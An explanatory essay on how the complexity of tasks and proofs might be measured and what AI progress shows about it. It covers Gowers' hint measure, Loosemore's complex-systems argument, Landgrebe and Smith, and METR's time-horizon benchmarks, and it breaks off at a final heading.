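### The shortest hint an expert needs

Mathematicians face a similar problem when they try to say how difficult a proof is. Several of them discussed a proof by an internal OpenAI model in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, May 2026). In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than *n*. The model found arrangements in which the number of such pairs grows at least as fast as *n*<sup>1+ε</sup> for some fixed ε above zero.

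In his section of the *Remarks*, Timothy Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the length of the shortest sequence of hints that would let experts reconstruct it. He credits the idea to discussions with Jacob Loader, Marco dos Santos and Anand Tadipatri. Experts without a *k*-bit hint could try all 2<sup>*k*</sup> possibilities, so the measure becomes roughly 2<sup>*k*</sup> + *t*, where *t* is the time they need to complete the proof with the right hint.

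For the unit distance problem, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample. Choosing between a proof and a counterexample takes one bit, but Gowers thinks this hint should count for more because it is surprising. For an expert who gave the conjecture a 5% chance of being false, learning that it was false would provide about 4.3 bits. Further hints would lead the expert to generalise Erdős's best construction, a square grid, using number systems called number fields. Will Sawin suggested a hint to try a sequence of increasingly large number fields, though he thought the expert would probably need more help after that.

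Gowers guesses that the complete sequence is fairly short, because many of the ideas were already in the literature. He thinks Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof about a related problem, the number of different distances between points, would need much longer hints. He gives no number of bits for either proof and admits he is "speculating wildly".

Melanie Matchett Wood, another contributor, believes that a group with the right expertise would have found a counterexample if anyone had asked them to look for one, which suggests that a short hint would have been enough. However, Jacob Tsimerman, also a contributor, had briefly looked for one. He thought of using increasingly large number fields, but found the approach intimidating and made no progress. Sawin explains that the natural generalisation of the grid gives Erdős's original bound for any one number field, so it gives no indication that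 changing the field would help. A short hint can therefore be very hard to find, and completing the proof can take a long time even with most of the hints.

If Gowers is right, the problem stayed open for 80 years without requiring many new ideas, so a long history of failure is weak evidence of conceptual complexity. His measure is relative to what experts already know, much as AlexNet's complexity can be measured relative to its training images. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, use a related idea when they count a theorem as new only if its proof is complex relative to the mathematics already available.

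### Hand-written knowledge and general methods

Common sense may be the best candidate for a problem that needs a long description. In 1984 Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project in which people entered everyday knowledge by hand as logical statements, for example that a person cannot be in two places at once. He expected a machine would need millions of these statements before it could understand ordinary language. The collection eventually reached tens of millions, but Cyc never came close to understanding language as people do.

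Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues against this way of building AI. In chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, he writes, researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge of the subject into their systems, and general methods that used more computation, mainly search and learning, later outperformed those systems. Language models fit his argument because they answer a wide range of common-sense questions, though nobody wrote the relevant knowledge into their training code.

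Sutton, like Lenat, considers the contents of minds extremely complex, but he concludes that engineers should build only the methods that can discover those contents. The success of language models shows only that a description of those contents can be short given the training data. That data includes an enormous amount of text in which people had already written down much of what Cyc's staff tried to enter by hand.

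Cyc's failure is also weak evidence about how much knowledge common sense requires. Cyc may have failed because it needed millions more statements, or because it needed a better way to use the ones it had. The general methods also contain human ideas. For example, the inductive bias of a convolutional network is an engineer's idea about images, though it takes only a few lines of code to write, while Cyc took decades of data entry.

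### Whether simplicity causes generalisation

Many researchers care about description length because they expect short rules to work better on new cases. If that is why machines succeed, a problem with no short solution should be hard to learn. In *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, Bennett (2024) denies that simplicity itself makes a rule work better on new cases. A rule's length depends on the language it is written in, but its success on new cases depends on what it allows and forbids. In a language with a separate word for every rule, all rules would be one word long, but some would still generalise better than others.

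Bennett attributes good generalisation to the weakness of a rule, meaning how many possible outcomes it is compatible with. Suppose a visitor to a house is told off for wearing shoes on the carpet. "No shoes on the carpet" and "no shoes on the carpet, and always sit on the sofa" both fit that experience, but the first is weaker and more likely to be right about other houses. It is also shorter. Bennett argues that useful languages tend to have short expressions for weak rules, so simplicity and generalisation are correlated without one causing the other. In his earlier experiments, choosing weak rules instead of short ones improved the rate of generalisation by 110% to 500%.

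His proof that weakness is the best guide assumes that all tasks in his formal framework are equally likely. Real tasks may not be, and a learner that knows which ones are common could do better with a different preference. A defender of simplicity can also reply that people don't use languages with a word for every rule. Description lengths in ordinary programming languages differ by at most the size of a translator, which matters little when the descriptions are very long.

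Measurements of trained networks don't settle the dispute. Yang and colleagues estimated networks' description lengths and found a correlation above 0.9 with generalisation error on CIFAR-10 and a similar dataset with 100 categories. But the estimate comes from prequential coding, in which a network saves bits only by predicting labels it has not yet seen. As Blier and Ollivier note, the code is short because the network generalises, so the correlation is partly built into the method.

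## The claim that intelligence depends on complex-system behaviour

Description length measures how much someone must put into a machine, but not whether anyone could work out what to put in. If intelligence depends on complex-system behaviour, an engineer could know exactly what a vision or language system should do and still be unable to calculate how to build its parts. Richard Loosemore, a researcher in AI and cognitive science, used this possibility to argue against the usual way of doing AI research.

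### Loosemore's argument

In *The Relevance of Complex Systems*, a post to an online discussion list, Loosemore (2005) describes systems of many simple units that exchange messages and adapt. Most of these systems behave chaotically, and some freeze in one state. He reserves the term "complex system" for the few that develop orderly large-scale patterns. One example is the Game of Life, in which small patterns called gliders travel across the grid, although the rules refer only to single cells and their neighbours. He believes that no formula could derive a list of all the regular forms that appear from the rules.

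His argument, in outline:

1. Nobody can derive the large-scale regularities of a complex system from the rules of its parts.
2. Any machine with general intelligence will have the kinds of parts that produce complex systems.
3. AI designers usually choose the parts by working backwards from the behaviour they want.
4. So their designs will probably fail to reach general intelligence.

For example, a designer who wants a machine to weigh evidence by the laws of probability might give each part a small probability calculation. Loosemore compares this with covering a gently curved surface with flat tiles. The first few fit well, and problems appear only as the tiled area grows. Similarly, a system may work with a few facts supplied by a programmer but stop working when it has to learn from the world by itself.

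He does not conclude that AGI is impossible. In 2007 he proposed that researchers build many systems with different parts and test them systematically to learn which parts produce which overall behaviour.

In 2008 and 2009, the AI researcher Thórisson reached a similar view of the mind by a different route. He describes the mind as a large system of varied, densely connected parts and argues that any way of dividing it up ignores important connections. If he is right, even treating vision or language as a separate problem could be a mistake.

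### The concept-builder example

Loosemore illustrated the danger with an invented example. In it, evolution built minds from "concept-builder" units that constantly fight one another. Most are asleep at any moment, some have offspring, and some become obsessed with what a few of the others are doing. To someone examining their own thoughts, the result seems orderly. One unit appears to represent "chair" and another "upside-down", and when units have offspring, two concepts seem to have combined into a new one.

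An engineer might therefore build a tidy version in which every unit has a precise meaning and no units conflict. In Loosemore's story, this version doesn't work because the intelligence depends on the conflict, much as the balance of an ecosystem depends on competition between species.

An engineer who builds an artificial version of a natural system without the 1% that looks like pointless noise may be unable to repair it, even if the other 99% makes sense. According to Loosemore, the job the 1% has to do would not indicate what it looks like, so the engineer would have to search through all possible mechanisms. If the missing mechanism took 200 bits to describe, there would be about 1.6 × 10<sup>60</sup> candidates. He advises staying as close as possible to the human design.

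Loosemore presented the story only as an illustration, and it is not evidence. The search it describes is hopeless only if a nearly right mechanism works no better than a completely wrong one. But in the story the mechanism came from evolution, which works by keeping small improvements. If half-formed versions were useful to animals, an engineer could also look for the mechanism in small steps.

### Computational irreducibility

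The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if the quickest way to find out what it will do is to run it. A planet's orbit is reducible, because an astronomer can calculate where the planet will be in a thousand years without working through every day in between.

Wolfram's rule 90 is a cellular automaton that can be predicted without simulating every step. A cell is on in the next row if exactly one of its two neighbours is on now. After 1,048,576 steps (2<sup>20</sup>), a cell is on if exactly one of the two cells 1,048,576 places to its left and right was on at the start, so one comparison replaces about a million rounds of updating. Under another of his automata, rule 30, a cell copies its left neighbour's current state if the cell and its right neighbour are both off, and takes the opposite state otherwise. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for rule 30,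 but nobody has proved that there is none. Calling a system irreducible means claiming a lower bound on the computation needed to predict it, and such claims are as hard to prove here as elsewhere.

Mathematicians have proved a different limit for the Game of Life. No method can tell, for every starting pattern, what will eventually happen to it. This is because patterns in Life can imitate any computer program, so Alan Turing's 1936 theorem about whether programs ever stop applies to them too.

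People design things in such systems anyway. Enthusiasts have assembled working computers out of gliders and other small patterns. Programmers write useful software despite Turing's theorem, because they only have to understand the program they are writing, not every possible program. They combine parts whose behaviour they know, then test the whole. So the first premise of Loosemore's argument could be true while the conclusion is false. The conclusion follows only if intelligence depends on parts that engineers cannot combine and test in this way.

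### Four features of design

Loosemore did not rely on theorems about programs. He pointed instead to what complex systems have in common at the level of their parts, and in April 2008 he listed four features:

- *Memory*: what a part does now depends on stored information about what it did before.
- *Development*: the part changes its character over time.
- *Identity*: the result of an interaction depends on which individuals take part, not just on their type.
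- *Nonlinearity*: effects are not proportional to their causes.

Office gossip has all four. People remember what they have heard, change their opinions of colleagues, trust some individuals more than others, and may ignore a rumour twice but act on it the third time they hear it.

Loosemore wrote that these four features were enough. In his view, nobody understood any natural or engineered system that had all four, and no engineer had ever tried to make an artificial one produce an overall behaviour chosen in advance.

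Ed Porter, a member of a mailing list about AGI, challenged this on 23 April 2008. He was sure that many AI programs had all four features and worked roughly as planned, though he could not name one from memory. Loosemore replied about an hour later that he had meant nobody could extend narrow AI programs into AGI, not that such programs could not work. He wrote that researchers had hidden the effects of complexity by running their programs for short periods, in restricted environments, with symbols whose meanings the programmers had supplied.

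Porter's best example was Google's search system. It stored information, adapted its indexes, distinguished individual users and made nonlinear decisions, and it had been stable for about a decade. The next morning he asked everyone on the list for more cases. He later wrote that several people had described systems with all four features that generally worked as designed, and that Loosemore had finally retracted most of his claim. But Loosemore had stated the narrower claim the evening before, presenting it as what he had meant all along.

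However, Porter was right about the wording. The original statement covered any engineering system and did not mention AGI or size. The narrower version is harder to test, because Loosemore gave no way to tell how large or how general a system must be before the four features prevent its designers from succeeding.

Modern neural networks are a better test of the original statement than anything available in 2008. A network in training has all four features: its weights depend on its past, they change over time, each connection has its own weight, and the units respond nonlinearly. Engineers still succeed in training the whole network towards a behaviour chosen in advance, such as predicting the next word, although they understand little of what happens inside. So engineers can get the behaviour they want from a system with these features, even though the features may well prevent understanding,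 as Loosemore thought.

### The demand for a prediction

In 2005, Yudkowsky had asked for a different kind of evidence, one piece of technical knowledge from this field that would help someone predict specific outcomes better than chance. He called the field chaos theory, which Loosemore regards as a separate subject with no relevance to AI.

In his reply, *Re: The Relevance of Complex Systems*, Loosemore (2005) refuses to give a specific case. He says his objection applies to a whole approach to AI, and he compares himself to Copernicus. At first, no observation favoured Copernicus's sun-centred system over Ptolemy's earth-centred one, which could match any planetary motion by adding more circles, so Copernicus could only claim that his system was simpler.

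The comparison helps Loosemore less than it seems to. Ptolemy's arrangement implied that Venus could never look nearly full, but in 1610 Galileo saw it nearly full through a telescope. Astronomers had a reason to abandon Ptolemy's system once the rival systems made different predictions.

Loosemore describes a system that would count against his argument. It would have to work, form increasingly abstract concepts, far from anything in its original programming, by interacting with a rich environment, and contain no mechanism liable to produce complexity. Language models meet the requirement about concepts reasonably well, since nobody programmed their concepts into them. They cannot meet the requirement about mechanisms, because training adjusts billions of interacting weights, and Loosemore would expect any system with adaptive mechanisms like these to become chaotic, dead or complex. If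 nearly every system that learns counts as complex, the second premise of his argument is easy to accept, but complexity alone is then no reason to expect a design to fail.

### Slow progress as evidence

Loosemore also argued that nobody could prove that the mind is a complex system. A proof would have to derive the behaviour of the whole from the rules of the parts, which he believed nobody could do. He did not expect clear evidence to appear if he was right, because researchers would always be able to blame their failures on too little work, start again with a new design and get stuck again. He thought the first fifty years of AI looked like this.

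Slow progress supports Loosemore's explanation only if it would be less likely under other explanations. But researchers would also have made slow progress if their computers were too small, they had too little data, or they had not yet found good learning methods. Suppose someone gives Loosemore's explanation a 20% chance, and thinks fifty years of slow progress would be 95% likely if it were true and 90% likely if it were false. The slow progress should then raise that 20% to only about 21%.

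Loosemore argued that the risk of intelligent systems being complex was great enough to assume that they are, though he did not claim to know this. But he also wrote that nobody could determine how great the risk was. Without even a rough estimate, a research group cannot compare it with the risk that his own method would fail.

Fast progress should be better evidence about Loosemore's theory than slow progress, because he expected the usual methods not to produce it. The large gains of recent years count against a forecast of permanent stagnation, but whether they count against Loosemore depends on which methods were the usual ones. He objected to systems whose parts people had designed to match the desired behaviour, and he wanted researchers to experiment with many systems. *The Complex Cognitive Systems Manifesto* (Loosemore, 2013) calls human cognition "almost certainly a partial complex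 system" and proposes software that generates large families of models. It bases its framework on a generalised form of connectionism, the tradition that produced today's neural networks. Loosemore could therefore describe the success of neural networks as support for his advice. If he can count both failure and success in his favour, neither is strong evidence for his theory.

### Conversation as a complex system

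Landgrebe and Smith, whose book argues that AGI is impossible, apply the idea of complex systems to particular abilities. Conversation is their most important case because they consider mastery of language both necessary and sufficient for AGI. They argue that nobody can build an adequate mathematical model of conversation, and that machines using inadequate models will fail, for example by answering a cry for help with a routine question.

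Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, lists seven features that they think make a system impossible to model well. Here they are with possible examples from a conversation:

| Feature | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evolving character | Parts and kinds of parts come and go | Friends invent a nickname |
| Element-dependent interactions | Effects depend on which parts interact | A joke amuses one listener and offends another |
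| Force overlay | Several basic physical forces act at once | The physics of speech |
| Non-ergodic behaviour | Averages over the possible states do not predict what happens | Typical replies do not reveal this person's reply |
| Drivenness | Outside energy keeps the system from settling down | Eating keeps people able to talk |
| Context-dependence | The boundary with the surroundings shifts | A passing siren becomes the topic |
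| Chaos | Small differences grow | A misheard word starts a quarrel |

Not all of these matter to a machine that talks. A chatbot that exchanges text doesn't have to model the physics of speech.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that no distribution exists from which anyone could sample adequate training material, and that nobody could collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately to any given conversation as a whole. In an endorsement printed in their book, the philosopher Ernie Lepore says that AI applies old patterns to new dialogue, and that this never works because every dialogue is different.

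But new cases often follow old patterns. Most long sentences are new, yet they follow familiar grammar, and a chess player can recognise a threat in a new position. To show that learning from past conversations must fail, someone would have to show that new conversations have too little in common with them, not just that no two are identical. Networks have also answered many new questions appropriately. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, remarks that ChatGPT arguably already gives responses that suit a conversation as a whole, although he denies that it understands them.

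### Impossible, or not yet possible

Rapaport accuses Landgrebe and Smith of confusing the claim that no currently known mathematics can model complex systems with the claim that no mathematics ever could. They say they mean the second, and give the halting problem, which Turing proved unsolvable, as an example of this kind of impossibility. Turing derived a contradiction from the assumption that a solution exists, but Landgrebe and Smith offer no such proof. They rely on the failure of existing methods and on the opinions of physicists such as Feynman and Heisenberg, who thought that the necessary revolution in mathematics would not happen.

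Rapaport also objects to their standard. They consider inexact predictions insufficient for an AGI, and when discussing self-driving cars, they ask for the reliability of mathematical proof. Human drivers aren't that reliable, and people also miss puns and respond badly in emergencies. A model that leaves things out can be good enough, and may even be better. One of Rapaport's sources points out that information about every atom of gas in a balloon would only distract the balloonist.

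One of Rapaport's own points mistakenly mixes different meanings of complexity. Landgrebe and Smith write that an approximate model of a complex system will deviate exponentially from reality. Rapaport takes this to suggest that complete models are "in NP", which would make it a claim about running time. But exponential growth of an error does not require exponential computation. Suppose an error starts at one millionth of the quantity being predicted and doubles every day. After 20 days it is about as large as the quantity itself. Starting with an error a thousand times smaller gives the forecaster about ten more days. Each extra day needs only one more binary digit of accuracy, which adds very little computation. Forecasts are limited because nobody can measure the starting state to arbitrarily many digits.

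In most conversations nobody needs such a forecast. A speaker answers the last remark, listens to the reply and corrects any misunderstanding. Feedback of this kind can control a system without long-range prediction. Simon mentions the Watt governor, a spinning device that keeps an engine's speed steady by responding to changes as they happen.

### How people cope

Simon divides Landgrebe and Smith's case into two arguments. The first is that people cope in a world full of complex systems that no computer could model adequately, so people can't be relying on computation. He replies that "cope" has two meanings. If it means controlling the world as well as someone with adequate models could, people don't cope. People don't know whether it will rain on their street at 3 p.m. a month from now, so they pack both an umbrella and suntan lotion. If it only means getting by, simple rules are often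 enough, and a computer can follow simple rules.

The other argument is that the brain is itself too complex for a computer to imitate. Simon accepts, for the sake of argument, that no model could predict every choice a particular person will make. But meteorologists can simulate a realistic hurricane even if they cannot predict the path of a particular one. Likewise, he argues, a machine could have human-level intelligence without being a copy of anyone. He compares such a machine to a 1980s drum machine, which could not reproduce a human drummer's fine timing but was still used to make music.

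Simon also responds to a short proof in the book, which concludes that computer programs can only model simple, rule-governed systems. He points to the Game of Life, a program that people have to run to see what it will do. A computer can therefore produce complex behaviour even if nobody can predict it. He leaves open whether some real systems cannot be adequately modelled, but thinks such systems probably exist, because mathematicians have proved certain questions about dynamical systems undecidable. Even if they do exist, that would not show that a machine has to answer those questions to talk or see.

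### Training on cellular automata

Shiyang Zhang and colleagues tested for a link between complexity and ability in *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (2024). They used the simplest cellular automata, in which a cell's next state depends on itself and its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible patterns, and a rule sets the next state to on or off for each pattern, so there are 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 rules. The researchers trained separate language models to predict the rows of cells that different rules produce, then tested the models on reasoning puzzles and on predicting chess moves.

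Models trained on rules with more complex behaviour generally did better on these later tests. Rules that lead to uniform or repeating rows produced weaker models, and so did many highly chaotic rules. The best results came from rules between order and chaos. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that intelligence arises from the ability to predict complexity, and that creating it may require only exposure to complexity.

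The result concerns the data a model learns from, not the parts that make up a mind, which are the subject of Loosemore's argument. The models all had the same basic design, so the experiment doesn't show that an intelligent system must work like a complex cellular automaton.

A simpler explanation for the best results is that these rules give a model the most to learn. A model soon masters a repeating row and can improve little on a row that looks random. Experiments by Finzi and colleagues fit this explanation, since their models kept improving longest on a rule that was neither quickly mastered nor effectively random. How much a model can learn also depends on what it has to predict. Rule 30 was effectively random for those models, which had to predict many steps ahead, but predicting a single step of it only requires a table with eight entries.

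An experimenter could separate these explanations by comparing cellular automata with other sources that offer as much to learn, such as artificial grammars. If only the automata improved chess and reasoning, that would be evidence that complex systems are special in some way. Even then, doing better than other small models on a few tests would fall far short of general intelligence.

### Simulating a complexity limit

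Teo Susnjak and colleagues are more pessimistic in *Over the Edge of Chaos?* (2024), suggesting that AI systems may have a critical level of complexity beyond which their performance stops improving or becomes unstable. They simulated the development of hypothetical AI systems, using benchmark scores to represent both capability and complexity. Simulated systems that passed an upper threshold began to perform unpredictably. The researchers also developed a method for detecting such thresholds in the simulated data.

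Because the simulations assume such a threshold, they can only provide evidence about what would happen if real systems had one. Using benchmark scores to represent both capability and complexity also makes it impossible to tell whether a decline came from too much complexity or from another difficulty that accompanies high scores, such as a shortage of good training data. A real test would measure complexity separately, for example by counting the connections between components, and vary it while keeping the data and training method the same.

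### What trained networks show

Neural networks fit part of Loosemore's description very well. Engineers choose a language model's design, measure of error and training method, rather than deriving its weights from a theory of language. They then find out by experiment what the trained model can do.

Yet they can calculate how to adjust the weights instead of searching blindly. In a tiny network that multiplies its input by a weight of 2 and then by a weight of 3, an input of 1 gives an output of 6. Lowering the first weight by 0.1 lowers the output by 0.3, and lowering the second by 0.1 lowers it by 0.2. Training repeats this calculation through many layers to work out how a small change in each weight would affect the whole network's error. For a network with a billion weights, this takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once, whereas testing each weight separately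 would take a billion runs.

This connects the parts to the whole, though only for small changes. Engineers cannot calculate the final weights directly, but they can calculate which way to adjust them at each step. Loosemore's search through all possible mechanisms lacks this guidance.

The method fails when a network amplifies small changes too much. If every layer doubles the effect of a small change, 100 layers multiply it by about 10<sup>30</sup>, and the calculated direction is useless for any step of practical size. Researchers met this problem in early networks and responded with designs that keep the effects within a manageable range. A chaotic enough system could not be trained this way, so Loosemore's warning would apply to any capacity that required such a system, but nobody has identified one.

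Engineers can also predict some overall behaviour by measuring smaller systems. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final error on one measure from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. It fitted a curve to the smaller models' errors and extended it, rather than deriving the figure from the rules of the network's parts. Specific abilities are harder to predict in this way, so this result does not show that networks are fully predictable.

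The closest thing to a test of Loosemore's concept-builder story comes from attempts to describe what happens inside a trained network. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI broke down GPT-4's internal activity into 16 million features, many of which seemed to correspond to recognisable concepts. When they replaced the original activity with a reconstruction from these features, the model performed only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation. The reconstruction had lost something important, as one would expect from Loosemore's story. The lost part might be structure that a better description would capture, or the kind of meaningless but necessary mechanism he had in mind. In either case, training had produced it without anyone needing to know what it was.

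## What failed benchmarks and long tasks show

People who call a task complex seldom have a theorem or a running-time curve to support the claim. Their usual evidence is that machines do the task badly. The University of Illinois, describing a project by the computer scientist Eyal Amir, said that people handle language and everyday scenes easily, while AI research "struggles with the complexity, amount of knowledge, and techniques required". But these failures show only what machines could do at the time. One way to test whether failure is good evidence of complexity is to look at how later machines did on the same tasks.

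### The problems people called AI-complete

In 2012 Yampolskiy collected the problems that researchers had declared or suspected to be AI-complete. They included vision, language understanding, translation and word-sense disambiguation (such as deciding whether "bank" means a riverside or a business). He added programming, which he defined as turning a plain-language description into a program that meets all the stated and unstated requirements. He wrote that no program at the time could do this outside narrow domains.

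Programming has the best-documented history since then. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) estimated that OpenAI's model o3 had an even chance of completing a software task that takes a skilled person about 110 minutes. The paper also found that models had become better at handling unstated requirements. Asked for the tallest building in the world in 1972, GPT-4o searched a table for the tallest building completed that year. The later model o1-preview considered older buildings too.

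Language models now translate and distinguish word senses, and networks have labelled the objects in photographs well since 2012, but progress in vision as a whole has been less smooth. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems and employs many of Kwa's co-authors, also measured the length of task that models could manage when they had to operate a computer by looking at the screen. According to a January note by METR (2026), these tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than the software tasks models could manage, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. In the same note, Claude 4.5 Sonnet manages only about two minutes' worth of making coffee in the real world.

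A model that can translate a novel but not make coffee lacks much of human intelligence, so ordinary translation does not require all of it. A defender of the label "AI-complete" can answer that the problems in the Jargon File were to build machines that see and speak as well as people do, and that nobody has built one. This answer defends the claim for the full problems but concedes it for the narrower ones that people actually worked on.

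Another version of the idea has done better. In *AI-completeness*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Chow (2007) calls a problem AI-complete if the methods that produce a solver for it would also produce solvers for every other problem that requires intelligence. The solver need not be useful for those other problems. Training large networks on examples has worked for translation, programming and images, which is the kind of transfer Chow had in mind, though it does not yet work for every problem.

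McCarthy (2007), in *AI-completeness*, replied to Chow the next day that the notion was worthwhile even though nobody had proved anything to be AI-complete. Yampolskiy later offered a proof that the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, is AI-complete. Any question that people can answer can come up in the conversation, so a machine that always passes can answer all of them. Chess is not AI-complete by this argument, because nobody can encode an arbitrary question as a chess position. The proof is correct but close to a restatement of the definition, and it does not apply to a machine that answers most questions but fails on some.

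### Measuring a problem by the human help it needs

Shahaf and Amir (2007), in *Towards a theory of AI completeness*, tried to replace the informal label "AI-complete" with a measurement. They added a person to the standard mathematical model of a computer, so that the program can send the person questions. They measured a problem's complexity by how much work the person does and how much the machine does. In the simplest version, each answer from the person counts as one step. Other versions count the person's time, allow for wrong answers, or let pay affect the quality of the work.

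These are some of the results, for a text of *n* characters or a conversation of *n* sentences:

| Task | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reading printed text | constant | polynomial in *n* |
| Turing test, person remembers the conversation | *n* | *n* |
| Turing test, machine resends the conversation every time | *n* | *n*² |
| The same, counting the person's reading time | *n*² | *n*² |

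The number of sentences sent grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length because the machine resends every earlier sentence with each new one. In a conversation of 20 sentences, it sends 1 + 2 + ... + 20 = 210 sentences in total.

The measure separates reading print, where a fixed amount of human help is enough for a text of any length, from conversation, where the machine needs help with every sentence. But these amounts of help are only upper bounds, because a program that converses without help would reduce the amount to zero, and language models have moved a long way in that direction. The simplest version of the measure also counts a person's answer as one step, however much work their brain did to produce it, so it cannot measure how much computation understanding takes.

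In 2003, Luis von Ahn and colleagues wanted tests that would keep automated programs off websites. Their definition, which Yampolskiy quotes, counts an AI problem as hard if no current program solves it and the AI community agrees that a solution is hard to find, so a problem stops counting as hard once a program solves it.

### Two benchmarks in fourteen months

Benchmark scores show that a problem judged hard may not stay hard for long. ARC-AGI-2 consists of puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems maintained by Epoch AI.

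| Benchmark | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% (Chollet and others, May 2025) | 92.5% (ARC Prize Foundation, July 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025, 50 problems) | 97.6% (September 2026, corrected set of 43) |

Score increases like these, within fourteen months of the mid-2025 results, rule out some explanations of the early failures. The puzzles don't need more computation than anyone can supply, and they don't require AGI unless the models of 2026 already have it.

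A low early score on a benchmark reflects how its makers chose the questions as well as how hard the subject is. Kwa and colleagues point out that some benchmark makers tested candidate questions on the best models of the day and kept the ones those models got wrong. METR mostly writes tasks that models cannot do yet but might manage in a year or two.

Scores could rise for reasons other than a general gain in ability. Developers may have trained their models on similar questions, in which case a model could do well on these puzzles and still fail on a new type. METR notes that developers can train models on any task that a program can mark automatically. The newer models may also have used far more computation on each question. The puzzles could then still be expensive to solve, and a table of scores without costs wouldn't show this.

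A problem with a wrong official answer makes a good model look worse, so removing such problems raises the score without any change in the model. Their removal can explain only a small part of the rise in the FrontierMath score. If the seven problems missing from the corrected set all counted as failures, the later score would still be about 84%.

Even a perfect score on a benchmark would not show that a problem is simple, because the questions have a fixed size and the network may have learned an enormous amount in training.

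### Human working time as a yardstick

Since each benchmark soon becomes too easy, Kwa and colleagues looked for a scale that could compare models years apart. They chose the time a task takes a skilled person. Their 170 tasks ranged from picking out a script from four file names, which takes three seconds, to speeding up a program for testing financial trades, which takes eight hours, and beyond. They timed people on most of the tasks and estimated the rest, ran each model about eight times per task, and fitted a curve to the results:

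P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*β*</sup>)

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task. The number *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and *β* determines how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is one hour and *β* is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

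A model's horizon is how much human work it can replace, not how long it can work alone, since models usually finish much faster than people. Kwa and colleagues found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

The logarithm of human time accounts for about 80% of the variation in average success rates on these tasks. But the same study contains several reasons not to treat human time as a measure of complexity.

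How long a task takes depends on what the worker already knows. Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors real repair jobs on METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Most of the difference came from the maintainers' knowledge of that software.

Some tasks are quick for people and hard for models. Writing simple comments in ten files took a maintainer less than five minutes, but models failed at it in about thirty attempts. In another experiment, researchers changed a task about finding a fact in a folder of documents. They gave the files meaningless names and removed the name of the report containing the answer from the instructions. People needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original instructions had mentioned the "AR report",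 and o1 often searched for that exact phrase, found nothing because the file had a slightly different name, and guessed. Without the name, it searched more widely. No single measure of the task's complexity can explain why the change made it harder for people but easier for o1.

The number of steps a model takes is also a poor measure of complexity. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, so a long record may only reflect the model's mistakes. Some very long runs also consist of simple decisions. In one benchmark, the model manages a simulated vending-machine business, and a run can exceed 20 million tokens.

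Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the scale rests on artificial tasks and a small, biased sample of human testers. METR argues that such errors hardly affect the trend, because the tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000. If every human time were double the true value, the doubling time would stay the same. This is a good defence of the trend, but judging how complex a particular task is requires an accurate time for that task.

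### Messy tasks

Kwa and colleagues suspected that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work, so they scored the longer tasks for "messiness" by counting how many of 16 features each one had. These included surroundings that change while the model is working, mistakes that can be permanent, and the lack of an easy way for the model to check its answer. The average task had 3.2 of these features, and none had more than 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15.

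Among tasks of equal length, models did worse on the messier ones. Each extra feature of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. Success on messy and tidy tasks nevertheless rose at a similar rate. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates for both kinds rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025. The researchers had chosen features they expected to trouble current models, so the size of the effect may not hold for later models.

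Messiness is different from complexity in any of the three senses. Several of the features describe tasks where nobody has written down what counts as success, which is the failure at step 1 of a demonstration. A model may do badly at such a task, even an easy one, because the instructions leave out what a colleague would know.

Later results are similar. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added longer and more open-ended tasks, and models remained weaker at judgment than at coding. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.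 The history of the other benchmarks is a reason not to treat these failures as evidence of complexity yet. Developers train models mainly on work that a program can mark, and judgment is hard to mark this way.

### Why METR distrusts values above 16 hours

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, researchers need tasks it usually fails as well as tasks it usually completes. By early 2026 the best models were completing some of the hardest tasks in METR's collection. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

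Adding tasks helped only for a while. In January METR (2026) enlarged the collection to 228 tasks, of which 31 took people eight hours or more. For most of the longer tasks, the human time is estimated rather than measured. METR later warned on the web page where it tracks the results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. A few results at the top of the range could move the time-horizon estimate by many hours.

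Having so few tasks also makes the results easier to influence. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that mattered most in 2025. The topics of these tasks were public, so a developer could have raised its model's time horizon by training on similar tasks, even unintentionally.

### Ord's constant failure rate

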